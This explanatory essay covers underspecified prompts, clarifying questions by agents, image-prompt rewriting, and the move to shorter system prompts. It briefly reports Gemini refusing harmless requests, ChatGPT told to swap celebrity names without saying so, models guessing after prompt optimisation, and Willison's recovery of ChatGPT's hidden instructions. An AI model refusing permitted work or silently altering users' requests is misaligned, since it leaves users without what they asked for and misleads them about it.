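Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026), in *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, gave GPT-4.1-mini incomplete prompts and found that how often it declined to answer depended heavily on the type of task.

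| Incomplete task | Declined to answer | Correct | Correct with the full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 95% | 1% | 96% |
| Multiple-choice mathematics | 57% | 25% | 94% |
| Medical questions | 2% | 88% | 99% |
| Short programs | 0% | 34% | 77% |

When a mathematics problem omits a train's speed, the model lacks a number it needs for the calculation. An incomplete description of a program looks much more normal, and the model can always write code that runs. It did so every time, and the code was usually wrong. It also rarely declined to answer the medical questions, but most of those answers were right.

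Optimising a prompt for higher scores can make this worse by leading a model to guess at problems it had correctly recognised as unanswerable. Richter and colleagues used a standard tool to optimise the instructions that came with the incomplete GSM8K problems. The share of problems GPT-4.1-mini declined fell from 95% to 16%, but it still got only 1% right.

The paper's own method, AGOPS, produces a checklist of what a good prompt for a type of task should contain. One language model is given an incomplete prompt, the correct answer and a draft checklist, and writes a fuller prompt without copying the answer. A second model attempts the task from that prompt alone. AGOPS keeps revising the checklist to raise the second model's success rate. The checklist for short programs includes whether a function changes its input and whether the order of the results matters.

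When Richter and colleagues put the checklist in the system prompt, the model used it to ask for whatever was missing. After ten rounds of questions, success on the incomplete programming tasks rose by about 33 points. The checklist can lead the model to ask about the order of the results even if it would have written the same program every time. The researchers haven't yet tested the checklists with real users, who may give wrong answers or lose patience.

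### When a question is worth the interruption

A rough calculation shows why agents have more reason to ask than image generators do. Asking saves time on average if:

chance of a wrong guess × time lost to a wrong guess > time needed to answer

If an agent would waste two hours on a wrong guess and a question takes the user five minutes, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above about 4%. If a wrong picture wastes one minute and a question takes 30 seconds, the agent should ask only when that chance is above 50%, so it is often quicker to make the picture and let the user ask for changes. For an action that the user can't undo, such as sending the payroll emails, even a 1% chance of error may justify a question.

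Pu and colleagues tested whether an agent asks fewer questions when the user is busy. They told Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to answer questions or that the user was a busy executive who should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. Across 300 attempts at the MCP-Atlas tasks, it asked the executive 124 questions, which raised the share of each task it completed by an average of 17 percentage points. It asked the waiting user 266 questions and gained 26 points. The additional 142 questions therefore added about half as much per question as the first 124.

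Some models also ask more efficiently than others. In the main MCP-Atlas experiment, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points by asking questions, but Sonnet asked fewer than half as many. An AI judge found that GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38% of the attempts in which it asked anything. GPT-5.2 also often packed several questions into one.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask a question when the answer could change the result. OpenAI acknowledges that the model may therefore stop when the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and carry on. OpenAI gives no figures for how often that happens or how often the questions prevent a mistake.

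Instruction files can add to these interruptions. Astra is more sensitive than its predecessors to AGENTS.md and similar files, and it can stop early if a file's guidance is unclear or conflicting. The experiments on AGENTS.md files used older models, so a badly written file may now cause worse problems than a few extra tests.

As a remedy, OpenAI suggests telling Astra to finish all the work it already has permission to do before it asks for approval. In the payroll example, the agent would calculate everyone's pay, write the emails and stop before sending them. The company could then check the finished spreadsheet and catch the mistake if someone noticed that the hours were from March. It would still have been quicker for the agent to ask at the start which attendance file to use.

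## What people write and what systems add before generating

Ordinary requests are far shorter than most test prompts. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded 2,155 conversations in which 1,058 people used language models for tasks they chose themselves. The median user message was 13 tokens long, or about ten words, while the replies were about 561 tokens. The long image prompts in LPD-Bench, by contrast, have at least 250 words.

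Customers of a real business write about as little. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that users typed a median of 19 words in 4,000 conversations with customer-service agents. Simulated users typed a median of 111 words to the same agents. Agents tested with simulated users may therefore get far more information than real customers would give, but this was only one simulator, and others may write less.

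It isn't clear whether people are writing more as they get used to chatbots. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that messages to Microsoft's Bing Copilot became about 1.5 times as complex over the study period. In WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, users' English sentences became slightly shorter.

A short message isn't necessarily incomplete, since "translate this into French" leaves little out. For their 2024 paper *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues used a language model to sort 600 English questions that people had asked chatbots by how complete they were. The model put 142 of them (24%) in the worst category, where a missing fact made it hard to give a good answer. For example, one person wanted to park near 72nd Street but didn't name the city.

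GPT-4 usually answered such questions anyway. Herlihy and colleagues suspect that its training encouraged this. The people who rate replies for preference training often see only one reply, and an answer can look more helpful than a clarifying question, even if it is wrong.

### Questions that rely on a picture

People leave out even more when they can attach a photograph. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) started with 86,052 questions with pictures from nine Korean websites, including forums about games, science and coding. Several rounds of filtering reduced these to 653, with an average length of 94 characters. One person had taken a hook off the ceiling and asked how to remove "this", meaning the metal part that was left.

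The researchers then had GPT-5.1 rewrite each question to include the missing information, and three people checked the rewrites. The hook question now mentioned a white ceiling hanger and a metal fitting. Models answered both versions of each question, and another model graded the answers against a short checklist, giving partial credit. The table gives the average scores.

| Model | Original question | Original question, with web search | Rewritten question, no search |
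|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.5% | Not tested | 56.7% |
| GPT-5 | 48.0% | 55.6% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 45.2% | 51.1% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 21.2% | Not tested | 43.0% |

For both models that could search the web, a clearer question helped slightly more than searching did. That makes sense, because a model has to work out what a word like "this" refers to before it can search for it.

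Some of the improvement comes from information GPT-5.1 added besides clarifying what the user wanted. It described what was in the picture and could use the web to check names. One person asked whether there were more baby dragons besides the three in a screenshot. The rewritten question named the game, *Genshin Impact*, and the character who sets the task, so the model answering it didn't have to recognise the game from the screenshot. Such additions may be why the smallest model gained the most.

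The filtering probably exaggerates the benefit too. At one stage, Choi and colleagues discarded 87.6% of the remaining questions because three older models had answered them well in their original wording. Answers to ordinary questions would have less room to improve.

### Why people leave things out

Writing takes effort, and people stop when more of it no longer seems worthwhile. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, describe this choice with a simple formula:

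quality = 1 − e^(−θsx)

Here θ is the model's ability, s is the user's skill and x is the effort the user puts into the prompt. If each unit of effort lowers the user's payoff by k, the best amount of effort is ln(θs/k)/(θs), which gives a quality of 1 − k/(θs).

Suppose θs is 0.5. If each unit of effort is a small burden, with k = 0.05, the user's best choice is to put in 4.6 units, which gives a quality of 0.90. If the burden is larger, with k = 0.2, perhaps because the user is typing with one thumb, the best choice is 1.8 units, which gives a quality of only 0.60. So a user can reasonably send a short prompt and accept a worse result.

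It can also make sense to write less when the model is better. If θs rises to 0.8 and writing still takes little effort, the best amount to write falls from 4.6 units to 3.5, and quality still rises to 0.94.

Some observational evidence suggests that people hold back information they already have. Jin and colleagues asked participants to record privately why they sent each message and what they thought of each reply. One user asked for help preparing for a trip in a message that read like any other travel question, but their private note showed that they were anxious and had little experience of international travel. Jin and colleagues attribute such gaps to the principle of least effort, the idea that people say no more than they need to. But they didn't measure effort, and the traveller may just have been embarrassed.

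People also discover what they should have said by looking at the result. The traveller got a standard checklist, noted that it was generic and ignored the conference part of the trip, and then asked for something more structured. Across the conversations, 57% of users' messages extended or built on an earlier task, while only 3% tried the same task again. Some of those people were probably still working out what they wanted. Others may have planned to ask for things in stages, and the count doesn't show how many did each.

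The researchers who reworded their questions to a deep research agent for Wen and colleagues had a similar experience.

Many people who ask a chatbot for an image don't send a second message in that conversation. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) analysed Australian conversations in WildChat and found that those about creating an image averaged 1.08 turns. Every conversation has at least one turn, so at most 8% of these went past the first. The average doesn't show whether the other users liked the result, gave up or started a new conversation.

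Finally, people may write less because they expect the model to understand. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 English prompts to ChatGPT from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. Explicit prompts named the action the user wanted, such as "translate", while implicit prompts, such as "here's the song", only suggested it. The share of implicit prompts rose by 14.9 percentage points. Users also became less polite and wrote more in fragments.

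More of the 2025 prompts were follow-ups, which can rely on what came before, but their share rose only from 53.8% to 58.3%. Even if every opening prompt had been explicit and every follow-up implicit, that rise would explain only 4.5 of the 14.9 points.

Šekrst and Karlić conclude that users have learned how much ChatGPT can infer. That is a reasonable reading, but they studied the wording of prompts and did not ask the users. All the prompts also came from conversations that people had chosen to share publicly, and what people share may have changed between 2023 and 2025.

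### Why a short prompt can confuse an image model

If people write ten words and the image model works best with a hundred, something has to add the rest. The mismatch begins with the text that developers use for training. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (Betker, Goh and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI dealt with it in DALL-E 3.

An image model learns from pictures paired with text, but much of the text that accompanies pictures on the web describes them poorly. For example, a photograph of a bathtub came with the words "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk", which mention neither the bath nor the room. Training on such pairs does little to teach a model to follow detailed descriptions.

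OpenAI therefore trained a second model to write captions. Its long caption for the bathtub mentioned a wooden accent wall, three hanging lights, a large window and a potted plant, and called the bathroom "luxurious". OpenAI trained DALL-E 3 on a mix of 95% machine-written captions and 5% human-written ones.

Training on long captions makes a model better at following long prompts, but it also makes short ones unfamiliar. To address this, OpenAI had GPT-4 expand the user's request into a long description before passing it to DALL-E 3. On DrawBench, a set of test prompts, this raised DALL-E 3's share of correct pictures from 70.4% to 81.0%. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion XL gained only about 3 to 4 points from the same expanded prompts. Their smaller gains fit the explanation that training on long captions makes short prompts unfamiliar, although the three models also differ in other ways.

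Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured the mismatch more directly in *i1*, while developing an open image model. They trained test versions of the model on the same pictures but with different mixtures of short and long captions. They then scored each version on GenEval, where higher is better, using the test's short prompts, the same prompts repeated several times, and the prompts expanded into paragraphs by a language model.

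| Share of long captions in training | Original short prompts | Repeated 4 times | Repeated 12 times | Expanded into a paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

The version trained only on long captions scored very poorly on the original prompts. Its score almost tripled when the researchers repeated the same prompt 12 times, although this added no information about the picture. Repetition raised the score by 0.32, more than half of the 0.56 gain from a proper paragraph. Much of the trouble with the short prompts was therefore their length rather than missing information.

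The version trained only on short captions had the opposite problem, and twelve repetitions lowered its score from 0.47 to 0.34. But expanding the prompt into a paragraph still helped, so expansion must do more than match the length of the training captions. It may, for example, specify how the objects are arranged, which leaves less for the image model to determine.

Zeng and colleagues trained i1 entirely on long captions and expanded short prompts before generation, because that combination scored as high as any they tried. The choice is sensible for their test, which checks whether a picture contains what the prompt requested, but not whether the user would have wanted the details the expansion added.

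### What the rewriter adds

The rewriter's instructions affect which details it invents. For i1, the rewriter is told to write a descriptive paragraph that still clearly includes everything in the original prompt. In 2023, OpenAI went further, telling GPT-4 that people wanted "detailed, amazing images" and that it should make their short prompts "extremely detailed and descriptive".

The instruction also included examples for GPT-4 to imitate. In one, the user asks for "a man holding a sword", and the expanded version describes a pale figure with long white hair in a dark forest, holding up a sword whose blade glows blue. In another, the expanded version of a prompt about a frog playing dominoes dresses the frog in a jacket and jeans and adds an elderly raccoon as its opponent.

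A plain request can also produce an exaggerated picture in this way. An image model that follows its prompt perfectly will draw the glowing sword, even without guidance or preference training, because the glow has already been added to the prompt.

In *Now add a walrus*, Willison (2023) describes asking ChatGPT for "a super posh pelican with a monocle watching the Monaco F1". ChatGPT turned the request into four prompts, for a photograph, an illustration, a watercolour and a vector image. Three of the four added yachts. When he asked for more like the first one, he got four photographs of pelicans, described as aristocratic, regal, distinguished and chic.

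ChatGPT had instructions to make the four prompts as different as possible, so some of the variety in the pictures came from the wording rather than from randomness in DALL-E 3.

ChatGPT presumably rewrote the requests for ever spicier ramen in the same way, so it could have added the fire and outer space to the prompts before DALL-E 3 generated the images.

Willison also recovered ChatGPT's standing instructions for writing these prompts. ChatGPT had to replace the names of living artists with descriptions of their style, and vary the gender and descent of people. It also had to replace named celebrities with generic descriptions without mentioning the change, even if the user asked for the prompt to stay exactly the same. These rules had understandable purposes, such as avoiding fake pictures of real people, but they meant that users couldn't rely on asking ChatGPT to use their exact words.

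### Copying a picture with and without a rewriter

A rewriter may add what the user would have wanted or spoil a carefully chosen description. Jahani and colleagues tested this in December 2023 by giving people a picture and asking them to reproduce it in words.

The analysis covers 1,893 people and 18,560 prompts. Each person saw one of 15 target pictures from business and marketing, graphic design, and architectural photography. The researchers randomly assigned people to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 with limited prompt rewriting, or DALL-E 3 with its usual prompt rewriting by GPT-4. To limit rewriting in the second group, they added a hidden instruction to leave prompts alone, which greatly reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Participants didn't know which model they were using or that anything might change their prompts.

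Each participant had up to 25 minutes and had to submit at least ten prompts. They received $4, plus $8 if their best picture was among the top 20%. The model had no access to earlier attempts. The researchers generated ten pictures from each prompt and used the image-recognition model CLIP to measure their average similarity to the target.

People using DALL-E 3 with little prompt rewriting produced images closer to the target than people using DALL-E 2 did. The difference was fairly small, at 0.0164 on the similarity scale, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. The DALL-E 3 users also wrote prompts that were 24% longer on average. Both groups used about the same proportion of nouns and adjectives, which suggests that the extra words were descriptive and not just padding.

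To find out how much the new prompts mattered, Jahani and colleagues sent the prompts written for DALL-E 2, unchanged, to DALL-E 3. This raised similarity by 0.0084, or 51% of the total gain. The prompts people had written for DALL-E 3 raised it by a further 0.0079, or 48%. Sending the DALL-E 3 prompts to DALL-E 2 brought no clear benefit, so the extra detail helped only when the model could use it.

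"About half" is a rough estimate. The reported p-value of 0.024 implies a 95% range of about 0.001 to 0.015 for the effect of the new prompts, which is between a sixteenth and nine-tenths of the total gain.

Automatic rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2, with a 95% range of 40% to 76%. People whose prompts were rewritten still did better than those using DALL-E 2, but only by 0.0069. The researchers found that GPT-4 had often added details or changed phrases in ways that didn't suit the task. An added sunset, for instance, would not help someone trying to copy a photograph of a plain white building.

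Rewriting may also have made it harder to learn from mistakes. A person who changed one word and got a different picture couldn't tell whether that word or GPT-4's rewriting had caused the difference. The experiment measured both effects together.

In the summer of 2025, the researchers ran a second experiment with the same models but a more open task, in which each person designed a logo from a short brief. One brief required a pine tree, hops and barley in the logo of a family-owned brewery in Vermont. Because there was no target to copy, a language model compared pairs of logos and chose the one that better suited the brief. It made nearly 21 million comparisons.

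| | Copying a picture | Designing a logo |
|---|---|---|
| People included in the analysis | 1,893 | 1,857 |
| Advantage of DALL-E 3 over DALL-E 2, in standard deviations | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Share due to the better model | 51% | 93% |
| Share due to changed prompts | 48% | 7% |
| Effect of automatic rewriting on the advantage | −58% | +3%, not clearly different from zero |

In this experiment too, people wrote prompts about 25% longer for DALL-E 3, but the extra length hardly helped. A brewery logo can be good in many ways, so it matters less who chooses the details. The judge was a language model, which may have rated the logos differently than a brewer would.

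The same rewriter was therefore harmful in one task and roughly neutral in the other. The main difference is probably whether the user already had a particular picture in mind. A parent editing a family photograph is in much the same position as the people copying a target, because the children should still look like themselves.

### When a hidden adjustment overrides the request

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people, three weeks after introducing the feature. Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, gives the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*.

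Google had adjusted the feature to show a range of people. He writes that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want everyone to have the same ethnicity. This default is reasonable because the request doesn't specify ethnicity and people all over the world use the product.

Google's adjustment also affected requests that already made clear what kind of people to show. Raghavan says Gemini should follow prompts such as "a white veterinarian with a dog" and "a Black teacher in a classroom", as well as prompts for people in particular cultural or historical settings. The adjustment "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and some of the pictures were inaccurate or offensive. Separately, the model had become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

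Someone who asks for a picture of a medieval English king normally expects it to fit medieval England, but may not mention anyone's ethnicity. A system that checks only for an explicit description would treat ethnicity as unspecified and vary it. To avoid this, the system also has to account for what the rest of the request implies.

OpenAI's instructions to ChatGPT from the previous autumn had a similar rule about varying people, but with exceptions. OpenAI told ChatGPT to keep to the intention of the original prompt and not to change the origins of fictional characters. These exceptions may not have worked reliably.

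Raghavan writes of "tuning" but doesn't say whether Google changed the model, added words to prompts, or did both. Either way, a user who clearly described a person could get a different one, and a longer prompt wouldn't necessarily help if the adjustment still overrode it.

### Testing short prompts through a rewriter

Suppose a researcher gives a commercial image generator two separate prompts, "a wedding cake" and a 200-word description of one. If the product rewrites prompts, the image model may receive two long descriptions. The experiment then compares details the researcher chose with details a language model invented. If the cakes turn out equally good, the rewriter may have guessed well, so the result does not show that the details were unnecessary.

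Turning the rewriter off doesn't completely solve the problem. An image model trained on long captions may draw a bad cake from three words simply because it rarely saw such short captions in training. The repeated prompts from the i1 experiments suggest a way to separate these effects:

| Comparison | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| The short prompt, once and repeated to the length of the long one, with no rewriter | The effect of length alone |
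| The repeated short prompt and the user's long description, with no rewriter | The effect of the user's information |
| The short prompt with a rewriter and the user's long description without one | Whether the invented details suit the user as well as the chosen ones |
| The user's long description, with and without a rewriter | Whether rewriting damages a request that was already complete |

Repetition is an imperfect control because no ordinary caption contains the same statement 12 times. A better control might add neutral sentences unrelated to how the cake looks, although the model could still draw what they describe.

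The rewriter may word the prompt differently for each picture, which can add variety. To measure how much variety comes from the image model itself, the researcher should save each rewritten prompt and generate several pictures from it.

This is possible with an open model but often not with a commercial one. In 2023, ChatGPT did let users click on a picture to read the prompt behind it, so Willison could see that it had added yachts to three of his four prompts. Without that text, he couldn't have known whether the yachts came from ChatGPT's prompts or whether DALL-E 3 had added them to suit Monaco.

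## How developers' advice has moved towards shorter instructions with reasons

A system prompt, like a prompt rewriter, adds words that the user never typed. The same one comes before every request, so one badly chosen sentence can affect thousands of people. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish advice on writing system prompts. Much of their advice in 2025 was about what to add, but in 2026 both companies told developers to start deleting text, with some large exceptions.

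### The advice in 2025

OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide*, from April 2025, recommends making instructions as specific and clear as possible. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally than earlier models, which inferred what people meant more freely, so developers sometimes had to spell out things they could previously leave unsaid.

For agents, OpenAI recommended three reminders: keep going until the problem is solved, look things up instead of guessing, and (optionally) plan before each step. OpenAI reports that these raised GPT-4.1's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software problems, by close to 20%. With its best prompt, the model solved 55% of the problems. It isn't clear whether the 20% means percentage points or a fifth of the earlier score. The score without the reminders would be about 35% in the first case and about 46% in the second.

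The prompt behind the 55% was much longer. It listed eight steps, described them again in eight separate sections, and included the instruction that the model's solution "must be perfect". OpenAI also advised developers that they generally didn't need capital letters or offers of tips, though its own prompt described poor testing as the "NUMBER ONE failure mode".

By August, some forceful instructions were backfiring. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* gives an example from Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, whose prompt told the model to "Be THOROUGH" and to get the "FULL picture" before replying. This had helped older models, which tended to gather too little information. GPT-5 already gathered plenty by default, and on small tasks the instruction made it search repeatedly for information it already had. After Cursor softened the wording, the model made better decisions about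 when to search.

The instruction "be thorough", like "make it better", doesn't specify an amount. If a new version of a model is more thorough by default, the same instruction can make it too thorough.

In October 2025, Anthropic also advised developers to write longer, more explicit prompts. It gave "Create an analytics dashboard" as an example of a weak prompt. The improved version added a request for as many relevant features as possible and an instruction for Claude to "go beyond the basics". This lengthened the prompt from four words to 22, but it still didn't specify what data the dashboard should show or who would use it. Someone who wants to check three numbers every morning would probably be better off with the original prompt, or with one that named the three numbers.

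### Fewer steps, clearer goals

OpenAI's 2026 *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises developers to describe the result they want and let the model choose how to reach it. It warns that older prompts often specify too much of the process, because earlier models needed more help to stay on track. With GPT-5.5, the extra steps can distract the model, stop it from considering better methods, or make its answers mechanical.

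One of the prompts OpenAI advises against tells the model to inspect one thing, then another, compare every field, think of all possible exceptions, choose a tool, use it and explain the whole process. OpenAI's recommended prompt for a customer-service task asks the model to resolve the customer's issue and lists criteria for success, such as basing the decision on the company's policy and the account data, and completing any permitted action before replying.

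This replaces process instructions with outcome instructions, but the description of success (46 words) is longer than the list of steps (34 words).

OpenAI also recommends keeping words such as "always" and "never" for things that have no exceptions, such as safety rules and required parts of an answer. For matters of judgment, it prefers a rule for making the decision. For example, a developer might tell the model to search again only if a required fact is missing.

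According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, the model was better than its predecessor at inferring what a user wanted and how much work to do, so developers often didn't need to prescribe every step. They still needed to provide background knowledge, firm constraints, success criteria and limits on what the model could do without approval. For coding agents, OpenAI had also asked developers using GPT-5.5 to state which tests they expected and when the agent should ask for help.

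Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* gives similar advice. Instructions written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can make its work worse. A brief instruction to keep answers short works as well as a list of every wordy habit to avoid. Anthropic's sample of a brief instruction still has about 90 words. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to begin with the outcome and to leave out details that wouldn't change what the reader does next.

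### What the companies cut and measured

Anthropic has shortened the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) reports that Anthropic removed 26 lines and added seven between two versions, taking the prompt from 188 lines to 169. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports a much larger later cut, of more than 80% of the prompt, for Claude 5 models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5.

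| | OpenAI, with GPT-5.6 | Anthropic, with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| What it removed | Repeated instructions and examples, and unnecessary detail in tool descriptions; no exact list for the tested prompts | Over 80% of the system prompt, including detailed rules, repeated tool instructions and guidance on reviewing code |
| Effect on test scores | Up by roughly 10–15% | No measurable loss |
| Effect on tokens and cost | Total tokens down 41–66%; cost down 33–67% | No figures |

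OpenAI's figures come from a sample of internal runs with coding agents. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks the sample covers or how it chose the runs, and it calls the ranges "directional". If it picked configurations that had improved, the average effect of shortening a prompt could be much smaller.

Part of the saving in tokens may come simply from the agent reading a shorter prompt at each step. If an agent takes 50 steps and reads a 10,000-token system prompt at each one, the prompt accounts for 500,000 tokens. If the rest of its work uses another 500,000, cutting the prompt to 2,000 tokens saves 400,000, or 40% of the total, even if the agent does exactly the same work. The higher scores are better evidence that the deleted text was making the agent perform worse.

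Anthropic's result is weaker, because "no measurable loss" depends on how small a loss the tests could detect. Suppose each version of the prompt gets one run on 300 tasks and succeeds about 70% of the time. If the runs are independent, chance alone could produce a difference of seven percentage points, so a real loss of three points could go unnoticed. Comparing the prompts task by task might detect smaller losses, but Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks or the scores.

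Anthropic also moved some of the deleted text elsewhere. It put its guidance on code review and verification into skills, which are instruction files that Claude opens when a task calls for them. Claude therefore doesn't have to read instructions on reviewing code while it fixes a spelling mistake. Anthropic put the instructions for each tool in that tool's description, and Claude now looks up some of these descriptions only when it needs them.

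Outsiders can't easily check the effect. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its consumer apps but not the one for Claude Code (Willison, 2026). Parts of that prompt are visible while the program runs, which made the 2025 comparison possible. But counting lines doesn't show how well the agent works without the removed lines, and the tests are private.

OpenAI raised its scores in 2025 by adding instructions and in 2026 by removing them, because the models had changed. GPT-4.1 had to be told to keep working, but that instruction doesn't help a model that already does so. Yang and colleagues' optimiser likewise left out requirements that a model would meet anyway. Removing instructions should also make the remaining ones easier to follow, since compliance falls as lists get longer.

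An outdated instruction can do harm as well as waste space. GPT-5.6 writes shorter answers than GPT-5.5 by default, so "Be concise" can now make them too short. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude Opus 5 checks its work without being told, so old instructions to verify everything can make it check too much.

OpenAI recommends removing one group of instructions at a time from a prompt that works, then running the same tests again. This is slower than deleting four-fifths of the prompt at once, but it shows which deletion caused a change. A large cut can improve the overall score even if it removes an instruction that mattered.

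### The rule about code comments

A comment is a note in a program for human readers, which the computer ignores. Claude Code's old system prompt told Claude to write no comments by default and never more than one short line. It also banned planning documents unless the user asked for them.

Anthropic made the rule because older models often wrote incorrect comments. But the rule was wrong for users with their own preferences about documentation, and for complicated code that needed several lines of explanation. Anthropic accepted those failures to avoid worse ones.

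The rule also clashed with other instructions. When Anthropic looked at how its own staff used Claude Code, it found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", because instructions from the system prompt, the skills and the user contradicted each other. Claude generally worked out what the user wanted, but it had to think about the conflict first.

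The new prompt tells Claude to write code that reads like the code around it and to "match its comment density, naming, and idiom". Here is how the two versions would apply in some ordinary cases, going by their wording and not by any test:

| Case | Old rule | New instruction |
|---|---|---|
| The project has almost no comments | No comments, which fits | Few or no comments, which also fits |
| Every function has a paragraph of explanation | One line at most, so new functions look unfinished | A paragraph for each new function |
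| One difficult calculation in a project with few comments | One line at most | Unclear, since matching the project also suggests very little |
| A new project with no code yet | No comments | Nothing to match |
| A project full of useless comments | No more of them | Possibly more of them |

The new version handles the second case better. It gives no specific guidance on the difficult calculation, even though one of Anthropic's complaints about the old rule was how it handled complicated code. Anthropic is relying on Claude to recognise when an unusually hard passage needs more explanation than the code around it, and says newer models have good enough judgment to do this.

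The replacement doesn't give a reason either. It is an outcome instruction that uses the existing project as the standard. This suits a coding agent, which can open the project and see its conventions. A human programmer who joined the team would probably follow them without being told. The test result for the whole prompt can't show how much this one sentence helped, and many coding tests check only whether a program works, which doesn't depend on the quality of its comments.

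Anthropic applies the same idea to CLAUDE.md, its equivalent of the AGENTS.md file. It advises developers to keep the file short and use most of it for surprises in the code, not for what is already clear from the code. That fits the earlier experiments, in which a warning about slow tests was more useful than a description of the code.

The advice on examples is less consistent. In The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic says that examples tend to constrain newer models, which he says are more imaginative than the examples. Willison reports that the Claude Code team thinks lists of things not to do can also lower quality. But Anthropic's general guide still calls examples "one of the most reliable ways" to control format, tone and structure.

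An example makes the output more like the example, which is useful when every reply needs the same format but unhelpful when an agent should work out for itself how to use a tool. Anthropic now prefers to make a tool's options clear in its design. For example, a to-do list whose entries can only be pending, in progress or completed needs little further explanation.

OpenAI's newer advice for GPT-6 still suggests a list of words and phrases to ban from the model's writing, including "delve".

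### What a reason adds to a rule

Anthropic's best-known example of giving a reason is about ellipses, the three dots that mark a pause or an omission. It recommends replacing the prompt "NEVER use ellipses" with one that explains that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and won't be able to pronounce them. Anthropic already used this example in October 2025, so its advice to give reasons came before the big cut to Claude Code's prompt.

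The rule about ellipses doesn't cover tables, web addresses or emoji. A model told that its answer will be spoken can put a table into sentences, name a website and leave out an emoji. If the user asks how to type an ellipsis on a phone, the model can also use the word "ellipsis" instead of printing one or refusing to discuss it.

A simple calculation shows when this matters. Let r be the share of possible problems that the rule names, c the chance that the model obeys the rule, and g the chance that it works out an unnamed problem from the reason. If the reason doesn't affect how well the model obeys the rule, then:

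share of problems avoided with the rule alone = rc

share avoided with the rule and the reason = rc + (1 − r)g

With r = 0.3, c = 0.95 and g = 0.6, the reason raises the share from 0.29 to 0.71. If the model is poor at such inferences and g is only 0.1, the share rises to 0.36. If the rule already names 95% of the problems, a reason adds little even for a capable model. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that reasons help most when the author can't list the problems in advance and the model understands the setting well.

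Explaining a rule could also weaken it. A model might use an ellipsis anyway if it decides that the speech engine will just pause there. Anthropic's better prompt guards against this by keeping the words "never use ellipses" next to the explanation.

Giving a reason also doesn't always resolve a conflict between instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5 guide includes a prompt that tells a medical scheduling assistant to always look up a patient's profile before doing anything else, and explains that this is to make sure the person is an existing patient. The same prompt says to send people with urgent symptoms to emergency services immediately. A human receptionist would see that the lookup can wait in an emergency, but OpenAI says contradictions like this often impair GPT-5's reasoning. OpenAI fixed the prompt by adding an explicit exception for emergencies.

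Anthropic recommends telling Fable 5 about the larger task, who it is for and what the result will let them do. The parent with the dim photograph could write: "I'm making an album for the children's grandmother. She needs to see their faces clearly. With that in mind, improve this photo." Anthropic says Fable 5 tends to do better when it understands the intent behind a request, but gives no measurement.

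Cursor's experience is closer to a test. Cursor told GPT-5 that users would see its edits as proposed changes and could reject them, so the model could be proactive. OpenAI reports that this improved performance on longer tasks. But the same prompt told GPT-5 almost never to ask whether to go ahead with a plan, so the improvement might have come from that instruction and not from the explanation. Pu and colleagues' prompt about a busy executive has the same problem, because it combined a fact about the user with an instruction about when to interrupt.

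A proper comparison would change one thing at a time. For the spoken answers, it could use these prompts:

| Added to the request | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Nothing | How often ellipses, tables and emoji appear by default |
| "Never use ellipses" | Whether the rule works, and whether it affects anything else |
| "A text-to-speech engine will read this aloud" | Whether the model can infer the rule from the reason |
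| Both | Whether the reason extends the rule or weakens it |
| The rule and an unrelated sentence of the same length | Whether extra words alone make a difference |

The researcher should count ellipses separately from the other problems, since a rule without a reason could do better on ellipses but worse on everything else. The same approach would work for training. The researcher could train one copy of a model on rules with explanations and another on the same rules without them, then test both in situations the rules don't mention.

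Some people can't state their reason, or don't know enough to state the outcome they want. In Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), Shihipar describes editing a launch video that looked muted. He suspected the colour grading (the adjustment of a film's colours) and considered asking Claude for several versions to choose from, but realised he didn't know what good grading looked like. He asked Claude to teach him about it instead. A parent who can see that a photograph looks wrong could do the same before asking for an edit.

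Shihipar also says that if instructions are too specific, Claude follows them even when it should change its approach. If they are too vague, it defaults to standard practice, which may not suit the job.

### Limits that still need spelling out

Advice for image editing still includes lists. OpenAI tells users of its current image models to say "change only X", name what must stay the same, and repeat those details with every new edit. One sample prompt for changing a woman's clothes names 14 things to keep, including her facial features, skin tone, pose and hairstyle, and four things not to add, such as logos. Skin tone is one of the things Playground AI changed in Rona Wang's headshot.

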